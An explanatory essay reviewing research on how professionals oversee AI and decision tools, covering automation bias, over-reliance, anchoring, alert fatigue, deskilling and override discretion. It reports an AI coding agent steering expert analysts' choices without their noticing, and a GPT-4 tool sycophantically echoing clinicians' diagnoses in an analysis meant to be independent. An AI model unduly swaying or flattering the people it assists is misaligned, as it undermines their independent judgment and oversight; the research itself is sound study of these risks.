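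This result supports much of the objection. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off the fair mark, and even teachers who believed a colleague had set the 5 ended up nearly half that far off. Labelling the mark as an algorithm's added only a fraction of a point to the error, and only when the mark was harsh. However, the study had no group without a proposed mark, so some of the 1.39 points may come from teachers who would have given a 7 or a 10 anyway.

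The direction of the effect is still worrying, because a mark that is too harsh hurts the pupil. If the result carries over to welfare, a benefits officer would be more willing to let an unjustified demand stand when a computer had proposed it.

The reason for the label's effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' views of the algorithm's ability and responsibility. Teachers who rated it highly were more likely to let the harsh mark stand. But teachers on average rated the algorithm well below the human colleague, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, the people a school would probably choose to supervise such a system.

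### A tool that gets worse

A hospital's tool may also work well for months and then begin to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a tool for detecting abnormal heart sounds. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with the tool's help. The researchers told participants that the tool had been 96 per cent accurate in its developers' tests.

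The tool was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed the sound wave from a different recording on the screen, as a clue that something was broken.

As the tool's accuracy fell, the participants' accuracy fell too, from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. There were only two possible answers, and in the last block the tool always gave the wrong one, so every correct answer meant rejecting the output. The over-reliance rate in that block was therefore about 42 per cent. Anyone who had realised that the tool was always wrong could have got every recording right by giving the opposite answer.

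Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the tool's. People often propose this as a remedy for automation bias, on the theory that someone who has already formed a view will weigh the output against it. These participants' unaided accuracy, measured by their first answers, stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. But from the second block onwards, they changed so many right answers to wrong ones after seeing the output that their final accuracy fell below their unaided accuracy. In the last block, 52 per cent of their final answers were right, against 65 per cent for the group that saw the output first.

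The researchers had predicted the opposite. Forming a view first gave no protection in this experiment, but one experiment with 24 people in each group is weak evidence that it does harm. There are also other ways to change the order and pace of work.

One possible reason, which Schlicker and colleagues offer tentatively, is that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the tool. In the group that answered first, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the tool did, even though those answers were no less accurate. Someone who believes that a tool is 96 per cent accurate can reasonably treat the first few disagreements as her own mistakes.

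After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the tool, 18 said they had noticed the drop in reliability.

Part of that failure is easy to understand. Suppose a doctor gets 80 per cent of recordings right by herself, and her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. When the tool is 90 per cent accurate, she agrees with it on about seven recordings in ten. When its accuracy falls to 60 per cent, she still agrees on five or six, and chance could easily explain a drop that small. When it is always wrong, she agrees on only two. The disagreement in the last block should therefore have been conspicuous, but most participants still didn't report a problem.

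The malfunction was probably harder to notice in the laboratory in some ways and easier in others. The participants had only a recording and a few facts about the patient, whereas a doctor on a ward might see that someone with a supposedly normal heart was struggling to breathe. But the ward doctor has other work to do, and a real tool may deteriorate more gradually than this one did. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients, are better placed to detect a malfunction.

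People can also know that a tool makes mistakes without knowing which outputs are mistaken. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with help from a biased AI. Afterwards, 93 per cent of those warned about errors said they had detected some, as did 81.6 per cent of those not warned. Yet participants who accepted the biased advice more readily, and so made more errors, also tended to find the AI more helpful, which means that the most favourable reviews in a survey of these users would come disproportionately from people the AI had misled.

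### When people reject the output

Some studies find much less over-reliance. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside chart, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors then saw the doses an AI recommended and said whether they would stop a machine from giving those doses. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

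The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, so the over-reliance rate was 17 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent, which also counts cases where doctors didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. On a real ward, that colleague might well have caught the error. But the abstract compares the 92 per cent with the 29 per cent of safe recommendations that doctors stopped, which doesn't include requests for help.

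The errors in this study were probably easier to spot. The researchers defined an unsafe recommendation as an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in a blood-pressure drug for a patient whose pressure was already high. They had also told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the tool on patients in real time.

The doctors seem to have recognised the errors from what they already knew. Usable eye-tracking data from 19 of them showed that they looked at unsafe recommendations 37 per cent more often than at safe ones, but did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more than usual. When the nurse followed a script arguing for an unsafe recommendation, doctors changed their dose only 5 per cent of the time.

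The 29 per cent is not a reliable measure of under-reliance, because doctors don't know the ideal doses in sepsis, and someone who stops a safe recommendation may prefer a different safe dose.

Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists relied little on the tool. Low reliance protects patients only when the output is wrong, and with an accurate tool it can be a bigger problem than over-reliance. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors would have done better by copying its answers.

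Over-reliance rates range from 17 per cent among the intensive-care doctors to about 30 per cent among the radiologists who saw GPT-4's wrong diagnoses and 50 per cent among Choudhury's nurses and physicians. Clinicians seem to over-rely on computers in everyday practice too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs.

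A deployer can't use any of these figures as the rate at which its own staff will miss errors. The experiments also plant far more errors than a good tool would make. This exaggerates how many wrong outputs people would accept, because a good tool produces few of them. But people who have seen hundreds of correct outputs in a row may check the next one less carefully than people who have just seen the tool fail on half its cases. An office could measure its own rate by planting a few known errors in its caseload and, before they affect a claimant, removing any that staff accept.

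### When there is no right answer

All of these rates require a known correct answer, which many professional decisions don't have. For example, an analyst evaluating a job-training scheme can measure its success by how many people find work or by how much they earn, and experts could defend either measure. If a tool suggests earnings and she agrees, nobody can say that she accepted a wrong output. The over-reliance rate divides by the number of wrong outputs, so it can't be calculated here.

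Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, writes the code and runs the numbers, while a human expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that the company published in October 2026. They asked 50 professionals trained in causal inference, the statistics of estimating what an intervention achieved, to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The data concerned an advisory programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. Each participant had to estimate the programme's effect and recommend expanding or ending it.

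The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), participants chose whether to use crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs, whether to assess all the member farms or only those in the programme, which method of comparison to use, and whether to count farms equally or weight them by production. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation, but participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions required the agent to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

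On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

A coin flip decided which measure each agent favoured, so the agent's preference was independent of the merits and of anything the analyst already believed. If analysts whose agent favours yield per hectare choose that measure far more often than analysts whose agent favours the alternative, the reason must be the agent's influence, not that analyst and agent both recognised the better option.

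The researchers estimate that difference at 72 percentage points. Participants chose an option about 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent of the time when it favoured the other one. A simple model shows what this means. Suppose that a share *s* of choices follow the agent whichever way it leans, and that the agent has no effect on the rest. The unaffected choices will still match the coin flip half the time, so

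0.86 = *s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2

and *s* is 0.72. On this model the agent settled about seven in ten of the analytical choices. In another 14 per cent of cases the analyst and the agent happened to agree.

Participants who already had a view were 53 points more likely to change sides when the agent opposed that view than when it supported it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

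The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. But the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common one. This part of the analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the finding is confirmed, the agent influenced the result mainly through earlier choices of measure and method, much as the benefits tool influences decisions by selecting which claims the officer opens.

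The participants' own accounts gave little sign of this. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager who read only these justifications would have had no reason to suspect that a coin flip had shaped the analysis. More than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory explains little of this. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

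None of this shows that the analysts chose badly. Both options were defensible, and an analyst persuaded by a good argument hasn't necessarily skipped her own check. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been persuaded or may just have gone along. The objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also applies, because no group worked with a human colleague who argued for options chosen by coin flip, and a confident co-author might have been just as influential.

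KIberblick also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The delay is a flaw because registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but it matters little when the effect is as large as 72 points.

The analysts also had good reason to use the agent. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that AI cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. The agent was apparently very good at the parts of the work that had right answers, which may be one reason people also followed it on questions that had no right answer.

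A smaller study found a less favourable trade-off. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals with varying data science experience as they used an agent to complete a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more of the work finished more of the test, but they were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they completed less.

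An agent can influence far more analyses than a persuasive colleague, who affects only the few she works on. If thousands of analysts use the same agent and it always recommends the same measure, their studies will tend to reach the same conclusion, and a reader may mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. In the trial, a separate coin flip for each participant prevented this.

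## How the order and pace of work change judgment

The analysts who followed Claude Code's coin flips used the agent from the start, so they could adopt its choice before forming a view of their own. They might have chosen differently if they had settled on a measure before consulting the agent. Any deployer that installs a tool decides when staff see the output, how many cases they must clear in a day, and how much work it takes to disagree. It can test these choices by trying two arrangements and comparing the decisions staff make under each.

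### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever figure or answer one saw first. Suppose the benefits officer reads the warehouse worker's file and estimates £100 of undeclared earnings. She then sees that the tool estimates £300, and she settles on £200. Researchers measure the pull of the output with a ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (output − first estimate).

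She gave the tool's figure a weight of 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the figure, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, the average weight given to the tool's advice was 0.51. This doesn't prove bias, because averaging the two estimates is the best an expert can do if she and the tool are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. When the experts had to hurry, the influence of the tool's advice on their final answers rose from 0.41 to 0.48 in the study's regression, and the influence of their own first estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Relying more on the tool may be sensible when an expert's own estimate is rushed, but an office that speeds up the work also gives the tool more influence over the decision.

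### Making people think first

Doctors have long used checklists, diagnostic time-outs and instructions to rule out an alternative. Psychologists call these steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick judgment as someone makes it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people rarely weigh each recommendation and instead form a general rule about whether to follow a tool. If so, explanations do little good because hardly anyone thinks them through.

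The study's 199 participants were recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others decide first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

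| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When wrong suggestions appeared immediately, they lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. Across all the meals, however, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing designs found the ingredient about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice as well as some bad advice. That is worthwhile where following a wrong output is much worse than rejecting a right one, but not otherwise.

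The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is the best of them. In the heart-sound study, deciding first didn't help at all. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who enjoy it less. That was true for choosing the best replacement, but both groups gained about the same in spotting the right ingredient. None of the participants were professionals. A radiologist has more reason to think hard than a participant paid $2.50 for fifteen minutes, but may also have more cases waiting.

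People who have committed to an answer might also cling to it, which would be a serious drawback when the tool is better than they are. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of this. Fifty US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered four questions, and then revised their answers with help from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent among those whose patient was a white man and from 63 to 80 per cent among those whose patient was a Black woman. But the first answers left a lot of room for improvement, since only 12 per cent had initially made the correct choice to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. The study shows that doctors will change a first answer to a better one, but it doesn't establish how often they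 would change to a worse one.

### Who goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The 27 clinicians in the tool-first group could read the tool's analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the clinician-first group wrote their answers using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the tool. The tool could also show both groups where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know where the answers came from scored each one on a 19-point scale.

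The tool-first group averaged 85 per cent and the clinician-first group 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using conventional resources alone. Chance could explain the three-point gap between the two orders, since the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten points. The 75 per cent is the clinician-first group's score before they consulted the tool, not the score of a separate control group, and the tool-first group has no score without the tool. The clinician-first group's improvement therefore includes anything they would have gained from taking another look at the case.

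The paper gives two scores for the tool working alone. The 90 per cent in the abstract is the median, rounded up from 89.5, and the 87 per cent in the results is the average. The clinicians' scores are also averages, so 87 is the right number to compare them with. Comparing averages puts the tool two points ahead of the tool-first group rather than five, and a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. The tool's average also comes from only 30 answers, five for each case.

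The tool-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the clinician-first group on the decisions that would affect a patient most, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Within the clinician-first group, the score for these decisions improved in 36 per cent of cases after the clinician consulted the tool and got worse in 8 per cent. All but one of the declines were by a single point out of four, which could mean replacing the best diagnosis with a plausible one. A hospital would need to know how dangerous the worse decisions were before it found these figures reassuring.

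The clinician-first order also had an unplanned weakness. The researchers had told the tool to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but it received the case and the answers in the same message. They later examined 29 cases from each group. When the tool had the clinician's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had only the case. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

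A tool that repeats whatever diagnoses a doctor wrote will agree with her whether she is right or wrong, so its agreement should not make her more confident. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of that agreement is close to 1. She will probably feel more confident anyway when she gets her own three diagnoses back with reasons attached. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample came from just two of the six cases. A simple remedy is for the software to send the tool the case alone and store its answer before revealing the doctor's.

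### When the warning is wrong

A deployer can also keep the order of work the same and tell people which outputs to examine more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested this with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers planted serious errors in three of these recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, with each recommendation, a percentage rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

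This is one of the more encouraging results on automation bias. But the 7.6-point figure is an average over all the cases and combines the effects of two cues, so it doesn't show what physicians did when a wrong recommendation had a green light.

Some invented figures show why that matters. Suppose a system makes 50 wrong recommendations, and doctors without a light accept half of them, which makes 25 errors. A light turns red for 40 of the wrong recommendations and green for the other ten. Doctors then accept 20 per cent of the wrong recommendations marked red and 80 per cent of those marked green, which makes eight errors of each kind, or 16 in all. That is nine fewer errors overall, but doctors now accept eight of the ten wrong recommendations marked green instead of five, so the patients in that group are worse off. At these acceptance rates, a light that missed more than half of the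 wrong recommendations would lead to more errors than having no light.

The light would also turn red for some correct recommendations. If it did so for one in ten of them, doctors would see 95 false warnings alongside the 40 justified ones and might soon stop paying attention to red.

Planted errors are probably an easy test for such a light, because there is no reason to expect three other models to share a mistake that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT's own mistakes may be harder to catch. If a misleading detail in the case points to the wrong disease, for example, it may also lead the other models to rate the wrong answer highly. A hospital considering this design should test the light on errors that its own tool has made.

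### Minutes per case

All of these arrangements take time. In Everett's trial, clinicians spent an average of about ten and a half minutes on a case when the tool gave its assessment first, and eleven and a half when they gave theirs first. Excluding participants who did not follow the instructions raises the second average to twelve. An office that wants people to think first has to allow for the extra time.

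*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) sets out the constraint as an inequality. Real review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. When a tool makes V grow faster than an office can hire, L has to shrink. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. After promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. One might expect a more senior examiner to do better, which makes the decline more striking.

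Suppose the benefits officer has six hours a day to review 40 flags, or nine minutes per flag. About 86 per cent of flags are false alarms, so she should dismiss roughly 34 of the 40. If each dismissal requires a written paragraph that takes ten minutes, the paragraphs take 340 of her 360 minutes, which leaves 30 seconds to read each file. If she spent five minutes reading each file and still wrote every paragraph, she could clear about 26 flags a day. To meet the quota, she has to read less or accept flags she should dismiss, and her manager would see only that she had met it.

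When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, a court can give the other side a default judgment, but staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. They typically spend about four minutes on a case, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The participants in the paper's simulation were inexperienced, so they had up to ten minutes. When time ran out, the software marked any undecided requirement as satisfied. If a court used the same setting, running out of time would favour the party that sued.

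Tools can also save time, and the deployer decides how to use it. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds with and without an AI tool. The research team included staff of a company in the field. The tool identified all 100 cases of a severely narrowed heart valve. The cardiologists caught 84 per cent of them with the tool and 79 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their reading time per scan fell from six minutes to four and a half. A hospital could let them spend the time saved on the difficult scans, where they made most of their mistakes. It could also raise the daily list from 60 scans to 79, leaving no extra time to catch the tool's errors.

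### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people receive more warnings than they can usefully consider. Hospitals have studied it most, because their record systems produce so many pop-ups. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites one large health system where 53,106 alerts a month interrupted staff caring for inpatients and took up about 71 hours of their time, an average of less than five seconds per alert.

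Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, followed a new alert from its first day at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert reminded doctors to consider removing a urinary catheter that had been in place for a long time. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors received it 66,049 times and dismissed it 91 per cent of the time. They dismissed 72.5 per cent of all the alerts within three seconds and 13 per cent within one second, which is hardly enough time to read them. Doctors took an average of 5.9 seconds to deal with the alert the first time they saw it and 2.4 seconds by the sixtieth time.

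To test whether habit played a part, the researchers gave each doctor a habit score that started at zero and changed with every alert:

new score = old score + rate × (action − old score),

where the action is 1 for a dismissal and 0 for any other response. At a rate of 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score to 0.65, and then one proper response lowers it only to 0.59. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert, and the pattern held from interns to senior specialists. Part of the explanation lies in the alert's design. It came back every time a doctor opened the patient's record until someone acted on it, so the average patient set it off about 35 times. A doctor who closed it in one second may have remembered perfectly well what it said.

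An override rate by itself is a poor measure of whether people are paying attention, because overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46 to 96 per cent. The share of overrides that expert reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 60 per cent of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. But in nearly nine out of ten of those overrides, the doctor chose a reason such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient, so many of these doctors may have been acting with proper care.

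*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore recommends that managers also track how many alerts each group of staff receives, how quickly they respond, why they override alerts, and what happens to patients afterwards. The reasons matter most when the overrides are inappropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* is an older study of alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5 per cent of them, while the others overrode 70 per cent. The researchers checked 289 overrides and judged only 29 per cent appropriate.

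Doctors don't always override alerts more often as time passes. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning that appears only when a doctor prescribes certain painkillers to a patient whose genes make them process the drugs slowly. Doctors overrode 37 per cent of these alerts overall, and 40 per cent in both 2020 and 2024. The rate ranged from 4 per cent in emergency medicine to 57 per cent in rheumatology, where doctors may know more about the drugs and have fewer alternatives to offer.

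Hospitals still find it hard to remove poor alerts. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including clinicians who receive alerts and committee members who approve them. The committees worried about missing a safety problem or failing an inspection, and one member said the balance was "heavy toward over alerting". An information systems employee considered an alert "really good" if staff accepted it 20 per cent of the time, and admitted that the hospital had neglected to review old alerts. The people accountable for a missed warning have good reason to add more alerts, but it is doctors who have to dismiss them.

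The benefits office has the same choice when it sets its threshold. If its officers have time to examine only 296 flags properly, and they take them in no particular order, they will find more overpayments at the stricter setting, even though it flags only 100 overpaid claims and the original setting flags 160. They could examine every flag at the stricter setting and find all 100, whereas examining 296 of the original setting's 1,140 flags would find about 42.

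### Tools that staff stop using

Staff can also stop using a tool, and then its accuracy hardly matters. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested an AI stethoscope designed to detect heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. They randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive the device and training, and 109 to carry on as usual. After a year, practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

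The practices with the AI stethoscope had about 700,000 registered patients and recorded 12,725 examinations with it, fewer than two per hundred patients. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that after 12 months, 70 per cent of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently. Kelshiker blamed the extra steps it added to appointments and its poor connection to patient records.

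Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that doctors detected heart failure nearly twice as often in patients they examined with the device as in other patients, and irregular heartbeats three times as often. The device may have improved detection, but the difference could also reflect which patients doctors chose to examine with it, since the TRICORDER protocol left its use to their discretion. Doctors are more likely to use a special stethoscope on a patient who is breathless and has swollen ankles, and such patients would have had more heart failure anyway. Random assignment protects against this bias only in the comparison between practices, which showed no benefit.

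The doctors may also have had a reasonable complaint about the output. Digital Health reports that blood tests or scans found no heart failure in two-thirds of the people the device flagged for it. One correct flag in three is still a better rate than the benefits tool's, and missed heart failure can be fatal, so the false alarms may well be justified. But the doctor has to arrange the extra tests and reassure the patient, in an appointment the device has already made longer. A laboratory study of over-reliance wouldn't detect this kind of failure, because its participants can't stop using the tool.

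### Losing the skill to check

People who use a tool every day may become worse at the work it does for them, and therefore worse at noticing its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced such a tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before and 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

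Zhou mainly objects that the patients may have differed between the two periods. It isn't clear how the researchers selected them, or whether chance alone determined who was examined without AI once the tool had arrived. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. Sánchez adds that a seasonal change or an existing trend could have produced the same drop. However, the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so this difference alone should have raised the detection rate slightly. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

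*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer Norwegian trial, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of examinations in the three periods. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the tool, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it, though some of them did only a few examinations in that last period. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the final rate was about the same as at the start, so the less experienced doctors showed no measurable lasting improvement.

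This is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish result, because with only six experienced doctors, the Norwegian figures can't exclude a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a three-year study at a single centre that also found no decline, though developers of the tool were among its authors. The editorial says the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that every doctor in the Polish study had done more than 2,000 procedures. Together, the studies make a large and general loss of skill unlikely after a few months or years of this kind of assistance. However, they measured how well doctors find growths by themselves and didn't test whether doctors catch the software's mistakes.

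A deployer can check whether staff are losing their unaided skill by having them handle some cases without the tool. Asking them to record a view before they see the output would test that skill continuously. This may be a better reason to adopt the practice than its uncertain effect on the final decision. The test works only if people take the first answer seriously, which an officer with 30 seconds per file won't do.

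## When discretion to depart from a recommendation helps

An officer with plenty of time can still make things worse by overruling the tool, for example by dismissing a flag on a claim that really is overpaid. A deployer deciding how freely staff may depart from the tool's output needs to know how often their departures are correct. Researchers have tried to measure this in hiring, bail, sentencing and child protection.

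### More than a reject button

Discretion is the authority to use one's own judgment in choosing among permitted decisions, including decisions that go against a recommendation. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers and welfare workers effectively make policy when they use discretion. Their rules are too general or contradictory to settle every case, and they never have enough time or money to give everyone what the rules promise. In *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), Pokharel, Das and Fowler describe such a conflict in homelessness services. Policy requires caseworkers to put the most vulnerable household first, but evaluators often judge them by how many households stay housed, which favours the households that would benefit most.

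The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished weak discretion from strong discretion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion, because he must use judgment to decide who they are but can get the answer wrong. If his orders are to take any five men, he has strong discretion. People may call his choice foolish, but they can't say he disobeyed. Dworkin also called discretion weak when nobody can reverse an official's decision, such as an umpire's final call.

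The benefits officer has weak discretion when she decides whether the warehouse worker was overpaid, since the payslips can prove her wrong. She has strong discretion over whether to write off a small debt if the law lets her do so for any reason she thinks good. Researchers can count good and bad overrides only where they have a standard to judge them by. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from American bail decisions, where the law may allow judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence.

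To have discretion in practice, an officer needs a way to reject the output, information to check it against, time to examine it, a different decision she is allowed to make, and some assurance that rejecting it won't count against her. The effort required to reject a recommendation varies widely. Workers on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, needed a supervisor's approval to reject their tool's strongest recommendations (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Judges in Kentucky could depart from a bail recommendation by saying a few words such as "flight risk" over the phone (Albright, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, 2025).

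### The case for restricting overrides

The argument for restricting overrides is that statistical formulas predict better than unaided human judgment, and that people who overrule them mostly add noise and bias. If both are true, an organisation will make fewer mistakes by requiring its staff to follow the formulas.

The first premise goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In almost every study, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a tired or distracted person may not.

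Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review modern evidence on judges, including a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model chose which defendants to release before trial. The model could have cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Even a model trained to imitate the judges outperformed them, presumably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

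But most courts use much simpler tools. A systematic review of six tools used before trial reported how often each would score a randomly chosen person who went on to misbehave above one who didn't. The rates ranged from 64 to 73 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges working alone with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine factors. The tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' decisions, and it recommended cash bail too often. The first premise is therefore true of only some tools, so a deployer can't assume it.

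Evidence for the second premise comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for routine service jobs, which the median worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still choose whom to hire. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who left 6 to 7 per cent sooner.

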